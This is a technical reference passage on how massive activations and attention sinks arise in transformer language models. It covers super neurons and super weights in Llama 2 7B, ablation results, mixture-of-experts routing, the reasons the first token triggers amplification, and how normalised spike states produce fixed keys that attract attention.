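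The other five models each have a gating channel too. Mao and colleagues identified it as the channel in which the average inputs of the first and second tokens differ most. The last entry in each row of the table lists the columns with the largest coefficients that also have a cosine above 0.9, in absolute value, with the block's actual output.

| Model | Step-up block | Gating channel | Direction | Down-matrix columns |
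|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 310 | positive | 10411, 7890 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 717 | positive | 2427, 198 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | 1395 | negative | 5601, 3295, 3750 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 6 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| QwQ 32B | 10 | 4626 | negative | 11696, 1368 |

Some channel will always show the largest difference, so this search would find a candidate even in a model with no gate. The last column is stronger evidence, because Mao and colleagues ranked the columns using the weights and then found that they match the block's actual output. Where two or three columns together produce the large output, they have similar shapes and concentrate their weight on the same few output channels.

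### How the two accounts fit together

Both accounts contain the same sum over neurons. The quadratic form of Shangwen Sun and colleagues covers all pairs of input channels. Theorem 4.1 keeps only the diagonal entry of Uₖ at channel c and leaves out the neurons that SiLU closes. If the trigger direction s had nearly all its weight on channel c, then s·x would be nearly proportional to t, and λ(s·x)² would reduce to a constant times t². On this reading, the gating channel is the trigger direction in a model where that direction lies close to a coordinate axis.

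One could check this in the published weights of Llama 2 7B, to which both accounts apply, by computing s for the spike channels and measuring how much of it falls on channel 310. Neither group reports this comparison. It would need care with RMSNorm's learned gains, which Mao and colleagues count as part of the input and Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold into the matrices.

There are reasons to doubt that one channel opens the gate alone. The theorem describes a limit that the model can't reach, because with 2,048 channels a normalised entry can't exceed about 45 times its gain. And in an intervention described later in this reference, Mao and colleagues set channel 894 to zero in Llama 3.2 1B, and the first token remained a full attention sink. The sink collapsed only when they set the channel to clearly negative values, so other channels must also help to open the gate. Mao and colleagues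 allow that some models may need an account with several channels, which would be closer to a general trigger direction.

So the papers agree on the square law and the dependence on a few neurons. Neither requires the near-identity assumption, which fails in at least some models. It is still unclear how many input channels make up the trigger. The square comes from SwiGLU's product of two linear functions, and a later section covers models with other feed-forward designs.

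### The same neuron under several names

To look for a small number of neurons that produce the large output, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, measured the lengths of each neuron's gate and up vectors in the step-up block of Llama 2 7B. A few neurons stood out, including number 7890, and the researchers called them "super neurons". The first token's normalised input had a high positive cosine with the gate vector of neuron 7890, which opens the gate, and it also produced a very large value through the up vector. Later tokens had low cosines or negligible up values. Most of the neuron's weights in the down matrix were near zero, but a few were large, including the one for channel 2533, one of the model's two main spike channels.

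The neuron produces the large output because its gate and up vectors are long, the input matches both, and its sparse down-projection column sends the result to a few channels. Mao and colleagues found the same neuron, along with neuron 10411, through their gating channel.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) placed the BOS token first and recorded the neuron values zᵢ between the up and down matrices. Extreme values appeared there before they appeared in the hidden state. The paper defines the "top-k massive weights" as the gate and up rows of the k neurons with the largest values. In Llama 2 7B, the top two neurons are 7890 and 10411.

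The other line of research concerns "super weights", single parameters that matter disproportionately. Shangwen Sun and colleagues link the large entries they found in down matrices to earlier observations by Yu and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) places the super weight in Llama 2 7B at row 2533 and column 7890 of the "first" down matrix, which matches the other findings if the matrices are counted from zero.

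| Name | What it refers to | In Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Super neuron | a neuron with very long gate and up vectors | 7890, among others |
| Massive weights (top 5) | gate and up rows of the neurons with the largest values | 7890, 10411, 1192, 8731, 5843 |
| Super weight | one entry of the down matrix | channel 2533, neuron 7890 |
| Concentrated columns | down-matrix columns selected by the gating channel | 10411, 7890 |

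The searches used vector lengths, neuron values and products of weights, and all led to neuron 7890. It is clearly the main neuron, at least in this model.

The neuron numbers also help with the disagreement over which layer does the main write in the Llama 3 generation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues put it in the first layer, and Shi and colleagues put it in the sixth for Llama 3.1 8B. Oh and colleagues place the massive weights of Llama 3 8B in the second layer, led by neurons 2427 and 198. Mao and colleagues found the same layer and neurons in the DeepSeek model derived from a later Llama 3 checkpoint, which suggests that the main write happens in the second layer.

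### What happens without these weights

Oh and colleagues tested how much a model depends on its massive weights. In one test, they set the gate and up rows of the top five neurons to zero. In Llama 3 8B, these rows hold about 41,000 numbers, or 0.0005 per cent of the parameters. In another test, they kept these rows and set the rest of the gate and up rows in the same block to zero. The table gives perplexity averaged over three text collections and accuracy averaged over five question-answering tests.

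| Model | Original | Top five removed | Only top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2 / 73.0% | 122.7 / 39.4% | 21.0 / 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 / 80.1% | 7,707 / 38.9% | 6.9 / 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 / 81.3% | 1,135 / 38.1% | 5.8 / 76.4% |

Removing five neurons leaves the models no better than guessing, which would score about 40 per cent on these tests. Keeping only those five does much less harm. In Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, a single neuron is enough to bring accuracy close to its original level, while the largest models need about 30.

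Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates its learning on these weights. A simpler explanation is that the block's only essential function is to produce the large output. The residual sum carries everything else past the block, so the model can still answer most questions without the rest of the block's output, although perplexity in the 8B model more than doubles.

Removing five neurons makes Mistral 7B break down, as it does the Llama models, but Phi-3-medium and the Gemma 2 models are not sensitive to the removal. Neuron values in Gemma 2's early blocks are also much smaller, which fits the gradual build-up of large values described earlier.

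The large activations depend on more than a single super weight. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* approximated the down matrix with a low-rank matrix, a common way to compress a model, and found that restoring the super weight to its original value was necessary but not sufficient to recover the large activations. The derivation gives a reason to expect this, since the weight Dₖᵢ only scales the neuron's value, other neurons such as 10411 write to the same channels, and the ratios between channels depend on the rest of the column.

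*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) compares activations at super-weight positions with the typical activation in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Over 100 random prompts, the average ratio was 41 in layer 2, 52 in layer 3 and 50 in layer 21 of 24, compared with 5 to 10 in most layers. We would expect two early peaks and a late one if step-up and step-down blocks use the same kind of neuron.

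### The gains of RMSNorm

The derivation folds the learned gains into the gate and up matrices, so it doesn't show their separate contribution, which Shi and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B. The large values first appear in layer 7 of that model. In earlier layers, the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block produces outputs of similar length for the first token and the other tokens, but in layer 7 its output for the first token is much longer.

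Dividing by the root-mean-square size makes all vectors equally long, so only the gains can make their lengths differ afterward. For the first token's vector to end up longer, its larger entries must be in channels with large gains. Shi and colleagues confirmed this by computing the share of each token's squared length that falls in the channels with the largest gains. In layer 7, the first token's share was well above the average for the other tokens.

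The RMSNorm gains scale both factors of each neuron, the gate value and the up value, so their effect is also squared. Doubling the gain of the channel that triggers the block would quadruple the block's output. A modest difference between gains can therefore have a large effect on the output.

Shi and colleagues then deleted one component at a time. Without the RMSNorm in front of the feed-forward block, the massive activations remained but were much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, the first token still developed elevated values in the middle layers, but these shrank in deeper layers. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activations, while RMSNorm controls their size.

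The first deletion supports a role for RMSNorm but doesn't isolate the gains, because it also removes the division that sets the scale of the input. The second result is harder to interpret. A block in layer 7 acts only once, so it can't sustain anything in layer 20. More likely, other blocks write smaller values when the layer 7 block doesn't write a large one, and later blocks partly cancel them. This explanation would be consistent with the models that have two or more step-up blocks.

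### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with several smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores each expert for each token, and only the experts with the highest scores process that token. In such a model, the large values appear only if the router sends the first token to an expert whose neurons can produce them.

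Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two of them for each token. Oh and colleagues found that in most layers, the router spreads its scores for the BOS token over several experts, but in the second layer, where the massive activations arise, it gives nearly the entire score to expert 4. The leading neuron in that expert is number 7310, the same number as in Mistral 7B, an earlier model from the same company. With thousands of neurons, a coincidence is unlikely, so Mixtral may have inherited this neuron from the smaller model. Mixtral is also more robust than Mistral to the removal of leading neurons. Its accuracy fell considerably only when Oh and colleagues removed the expert's top 50 neurons, and even then the model didn't break down completely.

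*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the name "super experts" for such experts. On two text collections, the router consistently assigned them high scores for sink tokens. According to the survey by Su and colleagues, the scores for other tokens are more even across experts, and super experts are the main source of the large values and sinks in mixture-of-experts models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the large values form in steps over three layers, so in these models too, a single block does not always produce them.

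The routing results show which expert produces the large values, but not how its neurons compute them. Each expert in these models is an ordinary SwiGLU block, so the square law should apply inside it. Mao and colleagues name this extension as a next step for their account.

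## Why the first token triggers the block

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and everything outside the attention blocks handles each token separately. The step-up block can amplify the first token and not the others only if the first token reaches it with an unusual input. In models like Llama, only the attention blocks can make that input depend on position. (GPT-2 also adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which a later section covers.)

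Llama's rotary position encoding can't directly distinguish the first token from later ones. It changes only attention scores, and the first token's attention weight on itself is one whatever the score. The first token must differ because it has no other tokens to attend to.

### Attention with a single token

For token t, the attention block adds up contributions from every head h and every visible token j:

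F(t) = Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(t,j) xⱼ W_V⁽ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ʰ⁾,  j ≤ t

Here xⱼ is the normalised hidden state of token j, Aₕ(t,j) is the attention weight, and W_O⁽ʰ⁾ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h. For the first token every weight is one, so the expression reduces to

F(1) = x₁ W_VO,  with W_VO = Σₕ W_V⁽ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ʰ⁾

Shangwen Sun and colleagues point out that this is a linear map that stays the same for every text. They argue that it consistently steers the first token towards the trigger direction, where the step-up block amplifies it.

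In Llama 2 7B, the first token passes through two such maps before the step-up block, with one feed-forward block between them. In Qwen3 8B, it passes through seven maps and six feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks make the whole path nonlinear, but the rest of the text doesn't affect it, so the first token's hidden state at any depth depends only on which token it is.

This explains why a given token always behaves the same way in first position, but not why different tokens behave alike, since a fixed map usually gives different outputs for different inputs. The trained weights must also give nearly all tokens in first position a sizeable component along the trigger direction. The alignment doesn't have to be exact, because the square law produces large values even when it is well short of perfect. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of spike tokens still differ from one another just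 before the step-up block.

### Testing the whole vocabulary

The rest of the text has no influence on the first token's activations, so testing each vocabulary entry once covers every possible text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues placed each entry in first position and checked whether massive activations appeared.

| Model | Vocabulary | Spike when first | Share | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
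| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.6% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.7% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.8% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.9% | 106 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.9% | 112 |

The same tokens rarely spike at later positions, so in these models the position matters far more than the token.

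The tokens that don't spike in first position are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. Like other tokens, they attend only to themselves in first position and pass through the same matrices, so attending only to itself is not enough to make a token spike. Since RMSNorm removes the length of an embedding, its direction must matter, and training must have given ordinary embeddings something in common that the early blocks turn into the trigger direction.

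A special BOS token isn't necessary either, at least in Llama models. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models with and without the token and measured the percentage of heads in which the first position is a sink.

| Model | All layers, with / without BOS | Third layer onwards, with / without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69 / 89.40 | 95.39 / 95.35 |
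| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32 / 79.49 | 91.53 / 90.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.14 / 89.78 | 96.71 / 96.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45 / 1.87 | 87.91 / 1.92 |

In the Llama models, removing BOS weakens the sink only in the first two layers. In later layers, an ordinary first word is about as strong a sink. The first layers can detect BOS immediately from its embedding, whereas an ordinary word becomes detectable only after some computation.

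Mistral is a clear exception. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. Later tokens in a long text therefore can't attend to BOS, and they argue that such a model never develops a sink based on position and relies on the BOS embedding instead. The explanation is plausible, but Mistral differs from Llama in other ways, and testing it would require training two models that differ only in the window. The measure also covers only the first position, so another token could have become the sink without being detected.

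### The variance account

Li and colleagues start from what attention does to all the other tokens. Each of them receives an average of value vectors, and averages vary less than the things averaged. If the value vectors are independent and have variance σ² in some channel, an average with weights p₁ to pₜ has the variance

σ² (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₜ²)

For the first token, the bracket equals one. For a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, it equals one tenth.

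To check this in Llama 2 7B, they looked at the second layer's attention block, directly before the step-up block. They fed the model sequences of random tokens and measured, for each position, how much the averaged value vectors varied from one sequence to another. The variation was highest at the first position and fell sharply after it. The output matrix tended to give larger weights to the channels in which the first token varied most, with an average rank correlation of 0.32, and the first token still varied most after the projection. In their account, this outlier then activates super neurons such as 7890.

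Li and colleagues tested whether they could create an attention sink at a position other than the first token. They changed the attention mask so that the token at index 10 could not attend to any earlier token, while later tokens could still attend to it as usual. That token became a new attention sink in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

The second intervention left the mask alone and changed the token's averaged value vector o. With μ as the mean vector over many random texts and positions, they replaced o by

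o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

which stretches its deviation from the mean by a factor λ. As λ increased, the token at index 10 attracted more and more attention until it was a dominant sink. In a control experiment they multiplied the whole vector by the same factor, giving λo, and no such sink formed. For Llama 3 8B they compared λ = 1 with λ = 30 and again obtained a sink, but they report the control only for Llama 2.

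The mask experiment is the cleaner of the two because it changes one thing and uses no artificial vectors. If the mask applies in every layer, the first half of the result follows from the vocabulary test. A token that sees only itself goes through the same computation at index 10 as in first position, since the rotary encoding doesn't affect a token's attention score with itself. It should therefore spike in more than 99 per cent of cases. The experiment also shows that other tokens then attend to it, even though the rotary encoding has turned its key by a different angle than in first position.

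The amplification experiment is further from normal operation. A factor of 30 is far larger than the natural difference between positions, so the experiment can show what the later blocks respond to, but not that natural variance is large enough to cause the response. In both experiments, the reported result is the attention the token receives. The large activations that would link the intervention to the sink are inferred from how the unmodified first token behaves.

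### Do the two accounts agree?

The fixed-map and variance accounts both start from the fact that the first token gives itself an attention weight of one. Both also predict the result of the mask experiment, because the mask gives the token a fixed map and prevents the averaging. They differ on whether the step-up block responds to a direction in the input (the fixed-map account) or to high variance (the variance account).

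The second answer can't be literally right, because variance is measured across many texts, whereas the block processes one vector at a time. A BOS token's hidden state is the same in every text, so it has no variance (which is why Li and colleagues used random tokens), yet it still spikes.

The control experiment leads to the same conclusion. The first formula expands to λo − (λ − 1)μ, while the control gives λo. These differ only by a constant vector, so both have λ² times the original variance across texts, but only the first produced a sink. Its direction differs from the control's because it reduces the relative weight of the mean μ. When λ is large, the attention output outweighs the rest of the hidden state, and RMSNorm passes on little more than that output's direction. This is close to the direction of o − μ multiplied by the output matrix for the first formula, and of o multiplied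 by the same matrix for the control.

The variance account therefore makes better sense as a claim about distance from a shared mean. Averaging pulls later tokens towards this mean but leaves the first token's own contribution undiluted. Read this way, the variance account complements the fixed-map account by explaining why later tokens don't trigger the block.

Peng and colleagues offer a simple model of this kind. They treat value vectors as unit vectors arranged on a cone around a common axis, each with a cosine of α to the axis. The expected squared length of an attention output is then

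α² + (1 − α²) × (expected value of p₁² + p₂² + … + pₜ²)

which is largest for the first token. They propose that the feed-forward blocks detect and amplify this difference in length. In the first layer of three Llama models without BOS, the average length indeed falls with position:

| Model | First token | Second token | Index 8 | Index 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
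| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

Length alone can't explain why the first token has massive activations and the second doesn't. The second token's output is only 1 to 6 per cent shorter than the first's, and a square law would increase that difference to at most about 12 per cent. An explanation based on length also fits poorly with the control experiment, in which extra length had no effect.

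Their model predicts a larger change in direction. If the token at index 64 in Llama 3.1 8B spreads its attention evenly, the measured lengths imply an α² of about 0.45. The first token's output is then about 48 degrees from the common axis, and the output at index 64 is only about 8 degrees from it. But the second token's output is still at about 45 degrees, so this angle doesn't sharply separate the first two tokens either. The early blocks must respond to something more specific than distance from the mean.

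Peng and colleagues found a more specific signal in Llama 3.1 8B. After they subtracted the output of attention head 29 in the first layer, the first feed-forward block's up-projection already placed the first tokens of different texts in a separate cluster. After two layers, the first token's hidden state pointed in nearly the same direction in every text. Shi and colleagues found similarly stable directions in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, so a fixed BOS embedding can't explain them.

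### How one map can mark many tokens

The most detailed account of such a signal is for Llama 2. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that the first attention block maps first tokens and later tokens to linearly separable regions. A single gate neuron in the next feed-forward block, number 912, separates the two groups perfectly.

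In the first attention block, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so its attention score with itself is close to zero and most of its attention goes to other tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all of its attention goes to itself. Its output therefore contains its own value vector at full strength, which rarely happens for later tokens.

This also suggests how one fixed map can move thousands of different tokens into the first-token region. The matrix W_VO is a sum over 32 heads, and Yona and colleagues found that for many tokens the output of a single head is enough. The head depends on the token, with head 4 moving word fragments such as "Sch" and "Com", and head 30 moving words such as "elements" and "description".

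One test of the grouping used inputs of two tokens from the same group. After the second layer's feed-forward block, the tokens in "Sch Com" had hidden states of length 18.4 and 16.5, and those in "elements description" had lengths of 19.0 and 14.3. These are much longer than the hidden states of other tokens apart from BOS. But a vector of length 19 can't contain an entry larger than 19, which is well short of the 100 needed for a massive activation. The test supports the grouping but doesn't show that membership alone triggers the step-up block. The first attention block's behaviour was also specific to Llama 2. The Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral models shared only the later amplification by a few neurons.

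### Delimiters

Full stops and line breaks can spike in the middle of a text, even though they can attend to many other tokens there. Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute this to self-sinking, in which a token attends strongly to itself. The embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm gains, so multiplying by the gains makes them unusually long. Several early heads then make the token attend mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. The token is therefore almost as isolated as the first token, and the same matrices turn it towards the trigger direction.

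The extra length helps a token attend to itself because it scales both the query and the key. If the normalised vector becomes c times as long, the token's score with itself is multiplied by c², but its scores with other tokens are multiplied only by c. This helps only if the token's score with itself is already positive. In the first layer of Llama 2, that score is generally close to zero, so delimiters must either be an exception there or attend to themselves mainly in the second layer.

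Self-sinking doesn't explain why only the first full stop or line break spikes in Llama 2 7B. A property of the token's embedding triggers the spike, and every full stop has the same embedding, so something in the preceding text must prevent later ones from spiking. It can't be the first delimiter's massive activation, because that appears only after the relevant attention blocks have run.

Most boundaries in a text raise values in the massive-activation channel only slightly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested whether massive activations caused the large errors of a mathematical approximation at boundary tokens. Tokens at the edges of phrases and sentences had values only 1.2 to 1.8 times higher in that channel, with a gradual transition rather than a separate group of extreme tokens. Being at a boundary is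 therefore not enough to produce a spike, so any account of delimiter spikes has to explain a few special cases.

### Repeated tokens

If isolation matters because it leaves a token's value vector undiluted, a long run of identical tokens should have the same effect, since the average of many copies of one vector is that vector.

Yona and colleagues came to this by studying a known failure, in which a language model that has to repeat one word many times drifts into unrelated text. They prove that if k fixed tokens are followed by n copies of a token x, the final representation of the last copy converges, as n grows, to that of x as the only token in the text.

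The first attention block shows why. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B. The k prefix tokens then receive a combined weight of at most

k e^B / (k e^B + n e^(−B)) < (k/n) e^(2B)

which goes to zero as n increases. The rest of the weight goes to copies of x, which all have the same value vector in this block, so the output approaches what x would produce in first position. The full proof extends this through the later layers.

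Repeating a token induced a sink after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B Instruct and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The repeated tokens activated the same neurons as BOS, and setting those neurons to zero reduced the norm of the hidden state for both. This is good evidence that repeated tokens trigger the same mechanism as a first token, rather than just receiving similar attention.

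In Llama 2, however, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" produced no sink, even in runs of 1,200. These are common English tokens, unlike the exceptions in the vocabulary test, so they would probably spike in first position. Slow convergence is a more likely reason for the missing sink. The theorem guarantees only that the prefix eventually loses its influence, which can take a long time if a head attends strongly to the prefix.

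Li and colleagues attribute the effect of repeated tokens to variance, which attention doesn't reduce when it averages identical tokens. Both accounts predict this effect, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

When a text consists of one repeated token, every position receives the same attention output and has the same hidden state at every depth, so either all the tokens spike or none do. Gu and colleagues found that the sink disappears for such texts in Llama and Mistral models, as one would expect if many tokens share the attention equally and none gets much of it.

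Training can also move the sink to a token that isn't first. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models whose training sequences all contained a fixed mask token at a set position. The mask token replaced the first token as the sink when it was at position 2, but not when it was at about position 16 or later. At position 2, attention averages the token with little else, and nearly all tokens in the sequence can attend to it. Both advantages are weaker at position 16, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

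### A parallel in image models

Vision transformers split an image into patches, and every patch can attend to every other. No causal mask isolates any token, yet a few tokens still develop very large hidden states and attract attention. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, studied how this happens in CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder that represents each image with 256 patch tokens and one class token, which summarises the whole image. Typically, two or three patch tokens per image develop massive activations.

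In layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), the tokens that will become massive attend strongly to themselves and to the class token. Their hidden states grow mainly in layers 11 and 12. To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks, Lu and colleagues switched off attention in all four layers. Some tokens still became massive, but these included tokens that normally stay small.

They then prevented all tokens from attending to a chosen set of tokens and compared two versions of the model. One kept this restriction in layers 9 to 12. The other kept it in layers 9 and 10 and had no attention in layers 11 and 12. The same tokens developed massive activations in both versions. Attention in layers 9 and 10 therefore determines which candidates' activations grow, and the feed-forward blocks in layers 11 and 12 enlarge them.

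In CLIP, as in the language models, attention makes one token's input unusual and a feed-forward block amplifies it. In CLIP, however, the candidate tokens suppress one another through attention, and when Lu and colleagues masked the strongest one, another took its place. The first token in a language model has no such competition, because no later token can affect it.

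## How a large hidden state attracts attention

After the step-up block, the first token's hidden state has entries in the thousands. RMSNorm removes the hidden state's length, so these values can influence attention only through the hidden state's direction.

### A spike after normalisation

Normalised entries cannot exceed √d in magnitude, as Shangwen Sun and colleagues prove, because the length ‖h‖ is never smaller than any single entry. RMSNorm affects the other channels more drastically because it divides them by the same length, nearly all of which comes from the spike.

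Take a hidden state with d = 4,096, one entry of 1,000 and the rest about 0.5 in size:

‖h‖ = √(1,000² + 4,095 × 0.5²) ≈ 1,000.5

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/1,000.5, or about 0.064. The spike becomes 64 and the other entries about 0.03. Without the spike, those entries would be 1.

The table shows the same calculation for other spike sizes. Its last column gives the cosine between two tokens that have the same spike but unrelated values in all other channels.

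| Spike before | Spike after | Other entries after | Cosine between two such tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no spike) | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0 |
| 10 | 19.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 64.0 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| 2,000 | 64.0 | 0.02 | 0.9997 |

Most of the change happens as the spike grows from 10 to 100, when the two tokens go from almost unrelated to almost parallel. Doubling the spike from 1,000 to 2,000 changes its normalised value by 0.04 per cent and halves the other entries, which were already negligible. Beyond this point, a larger spike makes almost no difference to attention. This fits the training runs described later, in which spikes grew without producing more sinks.

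Real spike tokens usually have more than one large entry, so the ratio between the entries matters too. In the hidden state of Llama 2 7B described at the start, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The model has two spike channels, so the first two values presumably belong to the first token and the other two to a delimiter. The delimiter's values are less than a third as large, but their ratio is almost the same (1.68, against 1.69 for the first token). Normalisation gives both tokens magnitudes of about 55 in one spike channel and 33 in the other, and shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to 0.004 at the first token and 0.014 at the delimiter.

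Mingjie Sun and colleagues first described this effect. In the third layer of Llama 2 7B, they found that the normalised vectors of the first token and the full stop each had two distinct non-zero entries. Shangwen Sun and colleagues then found that the cosine similarities between the hidden states of spike tokens varied before the step-up block and approached 1 after it.

The direction also stays nearly the same from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues found this for the first token in Qwen3-4B. In their survey, Su and colleagues describe a similar result from OrthoRank, a method for selecting which tokens to process. Once the sink has appeared, the sink token's normalised hidden states at different layers have a cosine similarity close to 1, while the other tokens' hidden states gradually become more similar to the sink token's.

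GPT-2 and Phi-2 use LayerNorm, which is older than RMSNorm and also subtracts the vector's mean and adds a learned bias. A very large entry also dominates LayerNorm's divisor, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues observed the same collapse in Phi-2.

The learned gain makes the result less extreme. Li and colleagues examined the first token's normalised vector in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B (the third layer, since they count from zero). Channel 2533 had a magnitude of 1.26, against a mean of 0.0048, which gives a "dominance ratio" of 263. Before the gain is applied, this entry should be about 33 or 55, so the channel's gain must be only 0.02 to 0.04.

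Li and colleagues treat this vector as pointing along the axis of channel 2533, which is only roughly right. Its thousands of small entries have a mean size of 0.0048, so their combined length is at least about 0.3, which puts the vector at least 13 degrees away from the axis. Part of the difference probably comes from the second spike channel, which is as constant as the first, but the rest can vary with the token.

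### From a fixed vector to a fixed key

If x is a token's normalised vector and w_c is row c of a head's key matrix W_K, the token's key is a weighted sum of rows:

k = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d

For an ordinary token, thousands of rows contribute and their weights depend on the text. For a spike token in Llama 2 7B, two terms dominate. With the gain folded into the matrix, the key is approximately

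k ≈ 55 w_A − 33 w_B

where A and B are the spike channels. Two rows can span at most two of the head's 128 dimensions, and Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that sink keys usually occupy only one or two. Because the weights 55 and −33 hardly change, the keys stay close to a single point even within that small space.

W_K is fixed, so the head computes nearly the same key for the first token in every text. Other heads and layers have their own key matrices, which turn the same input into different fixed keys. Shangwen Sun and colleagues therefore describe the large values as implicit parameters, and Gu and colleagues compare the first token's key to a learned bias.

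The same argument applies to values. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split attention outputs in Llama 2 7B into the contribution from spike tokens and the contribution from all other tokens. Within a layer, the spike tokens' contribution was nearly identical across later tokens and across texts. A head that attends mostly to a sink therefore adds an almost constant vector.

With rotary position encoding, the angle between a key and a given query changes with the distance between their tokens, even if the key is fixed before the rotation. But the encoding rotates some pairs of coordinates quickly and others very slowly, so a sink key can stay aligned with distant queries if the alignment depends mainly on the slow pairs.

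In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values were much shorter than the average for other tokens, even though its hidden state is huge. *SinkRouter* (2026), which describes a way to skip unnecessary attention computation, also reports that BOS keys are shorter than other keys and form a compact, stable group. A small gain in the spike channels, like the one inferred above for Llama 2 7B, could partly explain why these keys are short.

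### From the key to the attention weight

The logit for a query q and a key k depends on their lengths and on the angle θ between them:

logit = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √dₕ

A short key can therefore get a higher attention score than longer keys only through its angle with the query. Gu and colleagues measured both factors in Llama 3 8B. For the first token, the product of the query and key lengths was comparatively small, but the cosine was much larger than for other keys.

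*Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maximum lengths of queries and keys are often around 15 to 20. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a query and an ordinary key both have length 20 and the cosine between them is −0.1. With dₕ = 128, the logit is −3.5. A sink key of length 5 whose cosine with the same query is 0.6 gets a logit of 5.3, which is 8.8 higher even though the key is only a quarter as long.

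Softmax turns this lead into a share of attention. If one key leads n others by a gap g, and the others all have the same logit, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n)

| Gap | 63 other keys | 999 other keys | 99,999 other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 86% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 98% | 75% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 96% | 18% |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 62% |

The sink receives half the attention when the gap g equals the natural logarithm of n, which is 6.9 for 999 other keys. In the invented example, a gap of 8.8 would give it 87 per cent. For a sequence of 64 tokens, the length used for the sink ratio, a gap of about 3.3 is enough to reach the threshold of 0.3. A fixed gap gives the sink a smaller share of attention as n grows, which may be one reason Gu and colleagues found fewer sinks in longer texts.

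Real logits vary, and the largest ones take a disproportionate share of attention. If the 999 other logits followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, their exponentials would average about 7.4 instead of 1. A sink logit of 8 would then receive about 29 per cent of the attention rather than 75. A sink can be strong only if the other logits are consistently low or its own logit is far above them.

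### Why the other keys lose

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a sink can also receive high attention because the other tokens' logits are low. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the average logits of spike tokens were only slightly positive, while those of many other tokens were negative.

*KeyDiff* (2025), which introduces a method for choosing which stored keys to discard, gives a geometric reason. Most keys in a head lie at a small angle to the mean key, and most queries lie at a small angle to the mean query. The two means point away from each other in every head. Chen, Feng and colleagues measured the cosine between the means after excluding the first token, so the sink couldn't affect the result. They averaged this cosine over texts in four layers of each model.

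| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

In the Llama and Ministral models, a typical query points away from typical keys, so a sink key would get a higher attention score than those keys even if it were only perpendicular to the query. Qwen3 lacks this strong opposition, so its sinks must depend more on the alignment between queries and the sink key.

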